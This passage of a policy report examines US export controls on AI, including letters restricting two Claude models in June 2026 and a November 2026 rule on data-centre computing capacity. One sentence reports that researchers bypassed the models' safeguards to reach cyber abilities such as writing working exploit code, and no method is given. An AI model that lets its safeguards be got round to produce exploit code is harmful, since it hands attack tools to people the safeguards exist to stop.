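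BIS can also impose a licence requirement by sending a company an "is informed" letter. The name comes from the regulations, which require a licence once BIS has informed the company that it needs one. Commerce used this power on AI models in June 2026, while 4E091 was still in the regulations.

On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter requiring Anthropic to get a licence before any export, reexport or in-country transfer of its new Claude models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The requirement covered access by any foreign person, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that officials acted after another company told them that researchers had bypassed the models' safeguards and reached cybersecurity abilities such as writing working exploit code. Anthropic couldn't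 block only foreign users at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Lutnick's letter of 26 June lifted the requirement on Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners" and for the foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, reported on 30 June that the government had lifted the limits on both models after a Commerce review. Fable returned the next day with additional safeguards, while Mythos remained limited to approved U.S. institutions, according to Mondaq's *Choosing Between U.S. And Chinese AI Models*, which also notes that nothing about the episode appeared in the Federal Register.

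The June letter was broader than 4E091 in almost every way. In 2026 Commerce stopped API access, which BIS had left unrestricted in 2025. The letter also covered Anthropic's foreign staff for two weeks, whereas BIS had exempted permanent employees from the weights control. Commerce named the models it was worried about instead of using a training-compute count.

That last difference may have determined whether the government could act. If Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were among the 2026 Claude models that took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, 4E091 never covered their weights, and the AI diffusion rule wouldn't have restricted them even if it had been enforced.

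The letter's legal basis is uncertain. According to Mondaq, the letter cited two authorities. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is section 744.22(b) of the EAR, which lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. The EAR provision fits a ban on Chinese users much better than a ban on all foreigners, including a Danish engineer at Anthropic's own office. Mondaq also says it is novel to treat a model as a controlled item and to claim that providing access to it is an export.

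Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, asks whether the weights, the computation or the capability would count as the export when a model answers a prompt. The EAR's rules on sending a file are clear, and 4E091 had relied on them by controlling only the weights. Hoefer is more concerned that a series of such letters can come to work like a rule without the public process a rule involves. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, calls export controls a blunt tool here because the weights stay in the United States while customers everywhere use the model.

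The main practical difference for developers is that under 4E091 they could work out before training whether their weights would need a licence, at least if their planned count wasn't close to the threshold, whereas under a letter they find out after release. A letter lets the government respond to what a model turns out to be able to do, which a training count can't show. Mondaq reports that in the same month another developer limited the release of its next models to trusted partners at the government's request, so companies may increasingly settle such questions before a letter is needed.

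### The search for a replacement

The first known draft of a replacement rule would have required U.S. approval for AI chip exports to anywhere in the world and sorted buyers by the number of chips they wanted. Commerce sent the draft to other agencies for review in late February 2026 and withdrew it in March. An official described it as preliminary, according to Business Standard's *US withdraws draft rule that called for permits*.

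According to Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*, orders of up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips would have received quick approval, while medium-sized buyers would have needed pre-authorisation and had to allow inspections. Buyers of 200,000 or more in one country would probably have needed an agreement between governments and would have had to invest in American AI infrastructure. If a GB300 is about as fast as the older B200 in 16-bit arithmetic, 1,000 of them would need about three and a half years to perform 10^26 operations at 40% utilisation, and 200,000 would need less than a week. The tiers would therefore have separated buyers who could train a model with that much compute from those who couldn't, without anyone having to count the operations in a training run.

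The November 2026 rule is the replacement Commerce had promised. BIS's press release describes it as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement within the government over whether to issue it. The rule has two main controls. The first requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned recipients whose suppliers report to BIS. The second, in the new section 744.24, requires a licence to supply chips to any foreign data centre that the supplier knows will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing to companies headquartered in the countries of concern.

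That limit equals about 760 H100s, less than half of what the AI diffusion rule let a buyer import each year under its low-volume exception. At 40% utilisation, those chips would need more than ten years to reach 10^26 operations in 16-bit arithmetic, but only about four months to perform the 3.3 × 10^24 operations used to train DeepSeek-V3. The new limit can therefore cover efficient training runs, which have produced strong models with far less compute than the old threshold. It also covers running a model, which the 2025 count left out.

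Capacity is also easier for a provider to check, because it knows how many chips a customer has rented. It doesn't have to predict the model's total training compute or find out how the customer trained the model before coming to the provider. BIS adds together the capacity of "linked" data centres that work as one, so an operator can't keep a customer under the limit by dividing its chips among connected sites. A customer that rented 700 H100s from each of several unconnected providers would apparently stay under the limit. This is a smaller version of the split-training problem in the 2025 rule, though unconnected sites are harder to use for a single run.

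A low limit also covers many customers with no interest in frontier models. BIS exempts systems used only to recommend products or content, and it will review licence applications case by case. A data centre that already provides this much computing to Chinese companies has 90 days to get a licence, until 17 February 2027.

Exporters now have to look further into data centres' customers and whom those customers serve. Holland & Knight reports that the requirement can apply if a data centre's customer comes from an unrestricted country but trains models for a Chinese company or provides models to one. If a data centre can't or won't supply enough information about its customers, BIS will presume that the exporter knew of the prohibited use.

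The law-firm summary *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (Legal 500, 2026) treats the rule as a successor to the 2025 framework, which is fair for chips and data centres but not for models. A Chinese company that rents fewer than 760 H100s in Malaysia can take its finished weights to China without a licence for them, subject to the catch-all controls.

The table compares the measures Commerce has used or considered since January 2025.

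| Measure | Status in December 2026 | What it depends on | Training count or capability test? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Entry 4E091 | Repealed | Training operations, with an exclusion tied to the best published model | Count, with an indirect capability test |
| Policy statement on training, May 2025 | Issued; catch-all controls still apply | Knowledge of a weapons or military-intelligence use | Neither |
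| Rule on chip licences for China, January 2026 | Issued | The chip, the buyer and licence conditions | Neither |
| Draft worldwide chip rule, early 2026 | Withdrawn | Number of chips | Neither |
| Letters to Anthropic, June 2026 | Restrictions eased, then lifted | Two named models | No formal test, but a reported cyber capability prompted the action |
| Remote access rule, November 2026 | In force | Chip capacity available to the customer | Neither |

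Congress has considered the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS restrict foreign adversaries' use of technology such as AI chips through cloud services. The bill wouldn't control model weights, and it had not become law by November 2026 despite some bipartisan support. WilmerHale points out that BIS had advocated for the bill, apparently because it thought it needed the extra authority. The firm therefore questions whether current law supports every part of the new rule.

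The uncertainty also affects controls on models. Section 734.9(l) applied when someone transferred a file of weights, which export law plainly covers, even if BIS's theory that a computing cluster is a "plant" was open to challenge. The new rule depends partly on BIS having the authority to license access to computing power. If a court rejected that authority, a Chinese company could rent as many chips abroad as providers would offer, and BIS would no longer have a rule to stop it from taking the trained weights home.
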